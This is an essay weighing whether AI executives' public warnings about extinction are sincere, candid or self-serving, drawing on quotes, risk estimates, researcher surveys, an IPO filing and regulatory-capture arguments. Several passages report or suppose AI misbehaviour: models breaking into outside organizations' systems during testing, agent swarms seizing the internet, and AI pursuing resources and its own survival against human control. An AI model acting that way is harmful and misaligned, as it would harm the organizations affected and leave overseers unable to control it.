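# Whether warning of AI catastrophe while building frontier models is candor or self-service

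## What AI executives have said about extinction while building frontier models

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, build the most capable AI systems. Their leaders have said publicly, some for more than a decade, that such systems might kill everyone or do comparable damage, and they have kept building them. Observers have argued since at least 2023 over whether this is candor or self-service, and in September 2026 the argument reached a mass audience.

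On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out. He denied that this was a marketing stunt, and said executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and voice more fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making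 an AI far more capable than any person pursue the goals its developers intend. He called the risk from present models low. The Hindustan Times article *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* printed both posts nearly in full.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Joe Benton, also a researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike had made a similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. According to Lichtenberg, his post got 6.1 million views, compared with more than 100 million for Coxon's.

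Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he gave up money to speak. But he had been at the company for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, as Mint reported in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His complaint was about the pressure of the race and where it leads. His and his colleagues' testimony about what executives believe comes from private conversations, and Coxon names no executive in the printed posts, so it is harder to check than what executives have said in public.

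### Frontier models and loss of control

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now. Most extinction warnings concern frontier models that nobody has built yet. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office that many of the company's most serious safety concerns might arise only with systems near human level.

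Some researchers expect people to lose control of such systems because of how developers make them. Developers choose a scoring rule and let a training procedure adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing out its behavior line by line. "We don't make them. We grow them," said Chris Olah, another Anthropic co-founder, in November 2024, according to a list of quotations kept by the campaign group ControlAI. A model that scores well may still have learned something its developers did not intend, and they have no reliable way to determine its aims from its internal numbers.

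Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, set out the next steps of the argument in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He argued that programs often satisfy their scoring rule in ways nobody predicted. He added that more resources, including those people are using, make almost any goal easier to reach, and that survival helps with many goals too. A machine could therefore wipe people out without hating them, just as people don't hate the bacteria they wash off their hands. Altman also thought self-improving software might progress slowly for a long time and then very fast. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, and it is the route to superintelligence that Hubinger said worried him.

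The other fear is that people will misuse AI, for instance that a group will use it to design a biological weapon. Speakers who talk about "doom" or "catastrophe" often have both dangers in mind.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of outside organizations during testing, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), which carried an Associated Press (AP) report. Some observers pointed out that people had first disabled some of the guardrails. The incidents are evidence that models can act beyond their assigned task. They are much weaker evidence that a future model would or could kill everyone, and the AP report said no one knows whether that is true.

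### The record from 2014 to 2025

Musk's warning is the earliest from the four executives in the record. In October 2014 he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", according to ControlAI's transcription. At the time he was running Tesla and SpaceX but no AI laboratory.

Altman's post followed in February 2015, before the founding of OpenAI, when he headed the startup investor Y Combinator. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He was ranking threats by how complete the destruction might be, and he gave neither a probability nor a date. The Royal Gazette, in *AI superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity, says Sam Altman*, later ran the phrase as though it came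 from a newly released open letter. Altman seems to have kept this view. ControlAI lists an October 2025 interview in which Altman, by then long in charge of OpenAI, was asked whether he still held it and answered "Yes."

A second remark from 2015 deserves less weight, and very little as an estimate of risk. In an on-stage interview, Altman said that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. ControlAI dates the remark to July, but Galef (2015) had already quoted it on June 6 in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*. Shin (2023) judged in Fortune that it was at least partly a joke. Altman also said in the interview that if he were Barack Obama, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research, so the concern behind the joke was probably real.

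In January 2023, when Altman was running the company that had just released ChatGPT, he told an interviewer that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". He again did not say how likely this was or when it might happen.

The best-known warning is a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published on May 30, 2023. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I." should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI (Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had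 voiced such concerns only in private.

The sentence contains no probability, deadline or remedy. Hendrycks told Roose that the brevity was deliberate, because it let people who disagreed about the particular risks and what to do about them sign. The brevity also meant that signing committed no company to anything. Two months earlier another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had circulated a letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. Musk signed it, but few people at the leading laboratories did.

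Hassabis has been the most restrained of the four. In October 2023 he asked for AI risk to be taken as seriously as climate change, and in February 2025 he said it seemed "insane" to him to claim there was nothing to worry about. None of his remarks in ControlAI's list includes a percentage.

### What the percentages cover

An extinction-risk estimate, often called p(doom), is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This definition is loose because people use the term loosely. Amodei and Musk have both given estimates. Amodei gave one in an interview that Fortune (2023) reported, and his most quoted figure comes from a September 2025 conference, covered in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The table lists the executives' figures alongside Hubinger's.

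| Date | Speaker and position | Figure | Event | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "that this will go wrong" | None given; he placed existential risk in the long term | Fortune |
| October 2023 | Amodei, same position | 10% to 25% | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None given | ControlAI |
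| February 2025 | Musk, chief executive of xAI | 20% | "annihilation" | None given | ControlAI |
| March 2025 | Musk, same position | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | Robots "annihilating humanity", in Senator Ted Cruz's question | 5 to 10 years | ControlAI |
| September 2025 | Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| September 2026 | Hubinger, team lead at Anthropic, not its head | Above 10% | AI killing all humans | The next decade | Hindustan Times |

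Only Musk's and Hubinger's figures are plainly about everyone dying. Amodei's 25% is broader, since a civilization could go very badly wrong with most of its people still alive. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* notes that he also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". In the reporter's interpretation, the 25% includes badly misused AI and threats to societal systems as well as existential risks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* still placed Amodei's 25% directly after figures from Musk and from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Hinton's 10% to 20% refers to extinction.

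News coverage also confuses the time periods. Hubinger was referring to the decade ending in 2036, but Axios opened its first report on the exchange with a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That is Coxon's deadline, and it leaves about four years.

Some estimates also depend on a condition, such as the arrival of human-level AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was asked in 2011 about extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, and answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", according to ControlAI. Someone who doubted such AI would arrive soon could accept Legg's range and still put the risk for the next ten years near zero.

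These numbers are rough personal judgments, since there are no past cases from which to calculate them. Musk gave nearly the same figure in February 2025 with no time limit and in March with a ten-year limit, which would be odd if either came from a careful model. Axios observed that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The figures show that the speakers consider catastrophe a real possibility, but they can't establish that one executive thinks extinction more likely than another does, or that Amodei's own estimate of extinction rose between 2023 and 2025.

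### The warnings of 2026

In a long essay published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. He distanced himself from "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). Yet he also judged the world "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, in a statement that ControlAI lists.

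In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, as Lichtenberg recounted. Coxon resigned in September, and the chief executives spoke again within days. Amodei said that the industry needed to slow down, and warned that without more work on safeguards a swarm of AI agents could be able to seize the internet within six to twelve months, ABC7 reported. Altman wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", though he did not mean that it should stop. Neither man was estimating the risk of extinction. Amodei's warning concerns a lesser disaster and has a much shorter deadline than anything in the table.

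Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, came closer to the older warnings. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and wrote that "most people could die" if that happened.

### Three readings of the warnings

People who argue about these statements often confuse sincerity, candor and self-service. A speaker is sincere if he says what he believes. He is candid if he also volunteers the beliefs his audience needs to know, and does not slant or withhold them for advantage. A statement is self-serving if the speaker makes it because it benefits him, whether or not it is true or sincere.

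A warning can be both sincere and self-serving, as when a chief executive fears his product and also knows that the fear makes it sound powerful. A sincere speaker can also be less than candid. If Coxon is right that executives tone down in public what they say in private, they are understating the danger as they see it, whereas critics accuse them of exaggerating it.

One view is that the executives and researchers give these warnings because they believe them, and that the public is better off for hearing them. Axios' reporters leaned this way after months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly worried.

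Critics say the warnings serve the companies, because talk of a technology that could end humanity raises valuations and invites regulation that favors the dominant firms. Tangermann writes in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He’s Creating Could Ravage Human* that the industry hopes to sell itself as the cure for a situation it helped to create. Many people read Hubinger's post as self-serving because it appeared weeks before a stock offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

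The remaining critics accept that the speakers are sincere but object to their continuing to build frontier models after warning of catastrophe. These critics think anyone who sincerely puts the chance of killing everyone at one in ten has a duty to stop. Coxon asked, "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" He answered that people at Anthropic believe no one else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first despite the risk. He called that a "hubristic gamble" and urged researchers to demand different conditions.

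## The case that the warnings are honest

People who take the warnings at face value think no hidden motive is needed to explain them. The blogger Scott Alexander set out this view in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* in October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned. He was answering three explanations that critics give for the warnings. The first is that the companies are hyping their product, since software capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The second is that talk of extinction keeps nearer harms, such as plagiarism and water use, out of the newspapers. The third, and most popular, is regulatory capture, in which an industry, or some firms in it, shapes rules for its own benefit. On this account, if AI is that dangerous, the government may trust only a few well-connected companies with it and ban the rest.

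Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies worry just as much as those inside, that the leaders expressed this fear before they had companies, and that the supposed plots "would be incredibly dumb". If he is right, the leaders believe their warnings, though they may still not be candid.

### Experts outside the companies

The most eminent researchers Alexander cites are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's models. Alexander quotes Hinton, formerly of Google, as putting the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn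 Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Bengio took up public advocacy in 2023. LeCun isn't worried, and Alexander notes that he runs a $3 billion AI company. But if a stake in an AI company is a reason to discount LeCun's view, it is a reason to discount Amodei's warnings too.

Others who warn of catastrophe have left the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although Alexander says the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit and later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at 50%. But he had joined OpenAI's board by the time Alexander wrote, so he no longer counts as an outsider.

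These people also know one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the nonprofits that dominate the field "a small world" and notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) writes that almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clearer reasoning. If they learned the argument from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than if each had reached it separately. Karpf, a critic of the industry, grants that the laboratory researchers "do believe what they are saying", but he denies that their belief gives anyone else a reason to share it.

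A survey of ordinary researchers avoids much of this problem. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, it emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 in one of six leading venues, including the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. It collected responses in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, as Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 responses.

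The main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the previous round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts gave each participant one of three versions: the general question, one limited to catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, or one limited to the next 100 years.

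In the 2024 round, the average answer to the general question was 18.3%, and the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts again used, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Alexander adds that 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority, and he expects a survey today would find more concern. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, though that question was about policy rather than the odds.

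The 51% isn't comparable with Hubinger's estimate of the chance that everyone dies, because it would include a researcher who expects people to survive but permanently lose power to machines. Wording also has a large effect on answers about the future of AI. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098.

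The low response rate matters too, because worried researchers may be more likely to answer. In a January 2024 comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the previous round, Christiano supposed that they were three times as likely to reply. In that case, if 40% of respondents saw at least a 10% risk, the share among everyone invited would be roughly 20%. In the 2024 result, 51 of every 100 respondents gave 10% or more. Applying the same correction, dividing 51 by three leaves 17, against 49 from everyone else, and 17 out of 66 is about a quarter. Christiano had little evidence for the factor of three, so this illustrates how far the result could move and is not an estimate of the true figure.

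Researchers can also be experts in machine learning without being experts in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. This makes the survey weaker evidence about the level of risk, whether a respondent's estimate is high or low.

Still, even a quarter of the researchers who publish at the main conferences would be far too many to dismiss as the companies' publicists. But the survey can't establish Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it drew on. This makes the survey a better sample of outsiders but a poor way to compare them with insiders.

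Outside agreement is also better evidence of whether a warning is true than of why someone gives it. If Hinton and half of the survey's respondents are right to worry, Amodei's warning has substance, but he might still repeat it because it helps Anthropic. The agreement does make it much harder to argue that the companies made the danger up.

### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's second argument addresses motive more directly, since nobody can voice a fear to promote a company that does not yet exist. His main example is Amodei. On October 27, 2013, Amodei joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a long conversation about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Alexander dates Amodei's first discussion of superintelligence destroying humanity to this conversation.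 OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and according to Alexander, Amodei did not work in the technology industry.

Taking part in such a debate shows that Amodei took the danger seriously enough to spend time on it, but does not by itself show how likely he thought it was. More specific evidence comes from 2017, when Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he mainly worked on safety, in a team that so far consisted of himself and Christiano. He worried about what would happen as more organizations saw how powerful AI was, and he hoped to get them to cooperate.

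The same year, Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed to executives that OpenAI avert a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to coordinate on a slower pace therefore has a precedent from nine years earlier, when he had no company of his own to protect. A critic who thinks he designed this remedy for Anthropic's benefit has to explain why he was already pursuing something similar inside OpenAI.

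Altman's and Musk's early statements fit the same pattern, but Altman published his 2015 blog post several months before he helped found OpenAI, so someone could read it as preparation for the new organization. Nobody could read Amodei's 2013 conversation that way, because it took place eight years before Anthropic began.

The journalist Garrison Lovely, who wrote about the executives' statements in December 2024, also trusts the early ones most. An employee of one of the companies, who had discussed the matter privately with "basically everyone relevant", told him the concern usually seemed genuine. This testimony is anonymous, but it agrees with what Coxon and Hubinger later said under their own names. Lovely also noticed that Altman had grown more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* named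 disruption to jobs as the only specific drawback. If fear were mainly a sales technique, Altman would probably have used it more as the sums of money grew.

But this explanation fits the later warnings less well. A belief held since 2013 does not explain why someone repeats it in a particular month, how loudly, or with which proposals. Amodei's call for a slowdown and Hubinger's post came shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, which it had done by December 1, 2026, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The old record is good evidence that Amodei was sincere in 2013 and 2017, and people do not usually drop such convictions as the technology gets stronger. It does not show whether he would have spoken in the same terms that September if Anthropic had had nothing to sell.

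### Whether fear would be a good strategy

Alexander's remaining argument is that a company would be making a mistake if it tried to profit from talk of extinction. Lovely reasoned that if fear of extinction sold AI, the heads of the richest technology companies would be using it. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large models, grew in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, and compared it to a microwave oven.

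Lovely found much the same at other large technology companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018, and his successor Andy Jassy wrote to shareholders in 2024 about the benefits of AI without mentioning extinction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, did sign the 2023 statement on extinction. But among the leaders of the largest technology firms, Lovely found only Musk saying outright that AI threatens human existence.

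Zuckerberg has since kept his distance from the warnings. Platformer criticized his 2026 manifesto on AI for treating safety as a matter of who holds power, when the pressing problem is whether people can control the systems.

*Unmitigated?*, a review by Saeri, Graham and colleagues published in October 2026, covers far more companies. The researchers studied the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 of the next 900. They checked 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for acknowledgement of any of 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model did the first sorting, and people reviewed each classification. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of about eight points either way.

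The companies that did mention risks mostly chose familiar ones such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues unintended goals. Almost no company mentioned firms racing each other at the expense of safety. This counts against the idea that big business in general has found frightening talk about AI profitable.

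This is weaker evidence about the companies whose warnings are in dispute, because Saeri and colleagues sampled only firms that were publicly listed in December 2025, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. They also warn that a company may recognize a risk without disclosing it. Annual reports also serve a different purpose from advertising, so a firm could leave misalignment out of its report while its chief executive talked about it on television.

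Lovely's comparison has a related weakness, because the same strategy can help one kind of company and hurt another. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so it loses sales when anything slows data center construction. Microsoft and Amazon have large businesses that don't depend on convincing anyone that AI is about to transform the world. A young laboratory has little to offer investors and recruits except the belief that it will, and a reputation for taking the danger seriously may set the laboratory apart from its rivals. Lovely didn't rule out that laboratories once needed doomsday fears to attract money and engineers, but he thought they no longer did. Regulation might also benefit an established laboratory, even if it doesn't benefit a chip maker. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules Amodei wants would burden new competitors more than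 Anthropic.

LeCun does not fit this explanation well. He too now leads an AI company much smaller than Meta or Nvidia, yet he still dismisses the danger, as he did at Meta. Amodei's opinion, as far as the record goes, did not change with his position either. This is what one would expect if both men mostly say what they think. But they are only two people, and investors may choose to back founders whose views already suit the pitch.

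*The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger thezvi, claims that AI companies discourage employees from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He thinks a company that wanted to spread fear as marketing would be unlikely to do this, and its most worried employees would not have to resign to speak.

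Interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research give the claim some support. The twelve interviewees were current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the only one from Anthropic had already left, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. But Palisade found them through its own contacts and says they are not representative. Hubinger, Marks and Benton were all working at Anthropic when they publicly backed Coxon. Restrictions on staff also don't rule out a messaging strategy, because a company could want the public to hear about the danger but prefer that its chief executive do the talking. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

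David Krueger defended the executives' sincerity before a Canadian parliamentary committee (transcript on openparliament.ca). He runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on society-wide risks from AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Krueger called the idea that extinction talk is a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false" because researchers had these concerns decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That history shows the companies didn't invent the concern, though they could still be using it to their advantage.

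Krueger commended the executives for acknowledging the risk, but allowed that they might sometimes exaggerate to hype their products. He thought they were a few years from building something that scared them and were desperate for someone to step in and defuse the race. He said they kept going partly because they expected others to build it if they didn't, and partly from "the desire to make tons of money".

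## The case that the warnings serve the companies

Many critics give money a larger role than Krueger does, but they disagree about how warnings would make the companies money. Some point to hype, distraction from nearer harms, or regulatory capture, the three explanations that Alexander rejects. Others think a cautious image helps a company before a share sale or an election.

People often treat these claims as one, although evidence for one may count against another. A company that wants to keep rivals out needs lawmakers to pass strict rules, while a company that only wants to look responsible can ask for rules and hope that nobody passes them. None of the four claims requires the speaker to be lying about the danger.

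### Danger as an advertisement

AI companies need enormous sums and have not yet proved they can repay them. Investors cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they rely partly on what insiders tell them. An insider who says the model could kill everyone also implies that it will be extraordinarily capable, and an investor who believes this will pay more for a share of the company. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, applies the same reasoning to customers, who may expect such a powerful system to handle office work easily. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not", and he accepts that the risk may be real. Richard Seymour is more critical in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He thinks that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their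 own work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilization at some undefined point in the future. Nobody can check such promises now, so they can hold investors' attention for much longer than ordinary hype, which tends to collapse when a product disappoints. But an honest warning about a distant danger is just as hard to check. The paper interprets what AI leaders have said and does not measure how investors responded.

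Critics can spread a company's sales pitch too. The scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and then objects to them. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw illustrates the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray". The ray stands for the exaggerated claim that Meta's technology is extremely good at making people buy things. A critic who accuses Meta of controlling minds repeats that claim in a disapproving tone, and may help Meta sell advertising.

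Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, think protesters are mistaken to treat AI as one autonomous threat. They trace part of the confusion to the name "artificial intelligence." Citing the linguist Emily Bender among others, they say researchers coined it in the 1950s as a marketing term, mainly to win funding for a workshop. They also find the present alarm odd because the people raising it are selling the product, whereas in the usual moral panic outside authorities exaggerate the threat from some marginal group.

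If warnings of danger make AI companies more attractive, investors should welcome them, and the companies should stress the danger most when raising money. The evidence on investors is suggestive at best. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, found the possibility of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish", meaning good for share prices. According to The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?*, Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026, and its shares rose more than 34% before falling back. The company was then worth about $2 trillion.

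That shows the warnings did not drive investors away, but not that they attracted anyone. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that people were buying because it felt like their last chance to make money before something worse happened. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that shareholders profit if the fears are overblown, and if everyone dies, it makes no difference what they owned. Investors can therefore ignore the risk of extinction when deciding what to pay for the shares, which could have risen just as much if nobody at Anthropic had mentioned it.

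Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public, is a better test because Anthropic wrote it for investors. Risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. Anthropic warns there that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

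The length of the risk section is a poor measure of how much Anthropic advertised the danger, though. The law requires companies to disclose risks, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. Anthropic's list includes ordinary problems such as losing key staff. The blogger Zvi read the relevant passages closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger "quite a lot", and tried to sound like a normal company. Lawyers discourage drama in such documents, so the restraint isn't conclusive. But if Anthropic thought fear of extinction attracted investors, it made little use of that fear in a document written for them.

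The companies' paid advertising doesn't fit the claim well either. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. The ones he describes encourage people to let AI organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. This doesn't refute his weaker claim that a warning can make AI look important whether or not anyone planned it.

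### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Companies have twice drawn wide attention by announcing that a model was too dangerous to release. Neither announcement was about extinction, but both warnings can be compared with what followed.

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce convincing fake news and other deceptive material. It released increasingly large versions over the following months, and the full model that November. In *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times, the columnist Parmy Olson writes that "nothing happened" except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building.

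OpenAI was thus the clearest beneficiary. Its fear may have been sincere even though no disaster followed, because a developer who is unsure how people will use a new tool may reasonably wait and see. But the delay isn't strong evidence of sincerity, since OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and lost little by waiting.

Anthropic had more to lose when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said the model could find flaws in a wide range of software, including operating systems and browsers. Some were zero-day vulnerabilities, bugs the software's maker doesn't know about. Anthropic gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, and started Project Glasswing with technology firms to protect important software before a wider release.

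Olson called the evidence "unsettling". She also pointed to the slick video that accompanied it and to Anthropic's hopes for a successful share offering. Without access to the model, she could not tell how much of the warning was scaremongering.

Later events make the warning about hacking look better founded than the one about GPT-2. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins in July, and by November The Business Times was describing a surge of attacks by AI agents for which companies were badly unprepared. These events show that AI hacking is a real problem, but not whether Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release in April.

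The vetted companies gained a chance to repair their software before attackers had similar tools, and their customers benefited too. Anthropic gained publicity and a reputation for restraint, though it presumably gave up sales to everyone it kept out. It would have received much the same publicity in April whether its claims were accurate or exaggerated. Outside testers could find out which by using the model to look for flaws of the kind Anthropic described.

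### Rules that smaller rivals can't afford

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring in regulation that would sideline its competitors, as Daily Sabah reported in June 2026. Yann LeCun has argued much the same.

On this account, frightened voters press lawmakers to act, and lawmakers require licenses, safety tests and legal paperwork. Many of these requirements cost about the same for a large developer as for a small one. Suppose they cost every developer $5 million a quarter. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zvi, so it would lose about 0.03% of its revenue. A start-up that took in $25 million that quarter would lose a fifth. Some start-ups would close or never open, and Anthropic would face less competition. Luccioni and LaCroix think licensing and limits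 based on computing power could have this effect, depending on how lawmakers design them.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how such rules can win support from people with very different aims. His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argued that lasting social regulation needs both moralists, who give politicians a respectable reason to act, and profiteers, who pay for some of the political work.

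This explanation does not depend on anyone lying. The Baptists meant what they said about drink, and the bootleggers' profits did not make alcohol harmless. Likewise, a rule that enriched Anthropic would not show that Hinton is insincere or that the rule is bad.

Yandle looked for the profiteers' influence in the details of a rule. Bootleggers would support a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking, since they wanted fewer competitors and just as many drinkers. The US Clean Air Act of 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental groups and also the producers of dirty coal, because their rivals lost their advantage. Yandle's other clues include exemptions for existing firms and stricter standards for newcomers.

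If Sacks is right, Anthropic should favor AI rules with these features, such as a license that existing developers receive automatically. Its support for a rule that covered only the largest models would count against him, because such a rule would burden the leading companies first. The companies' lobbying is better evidence than their speeches of which kind of rule they want.

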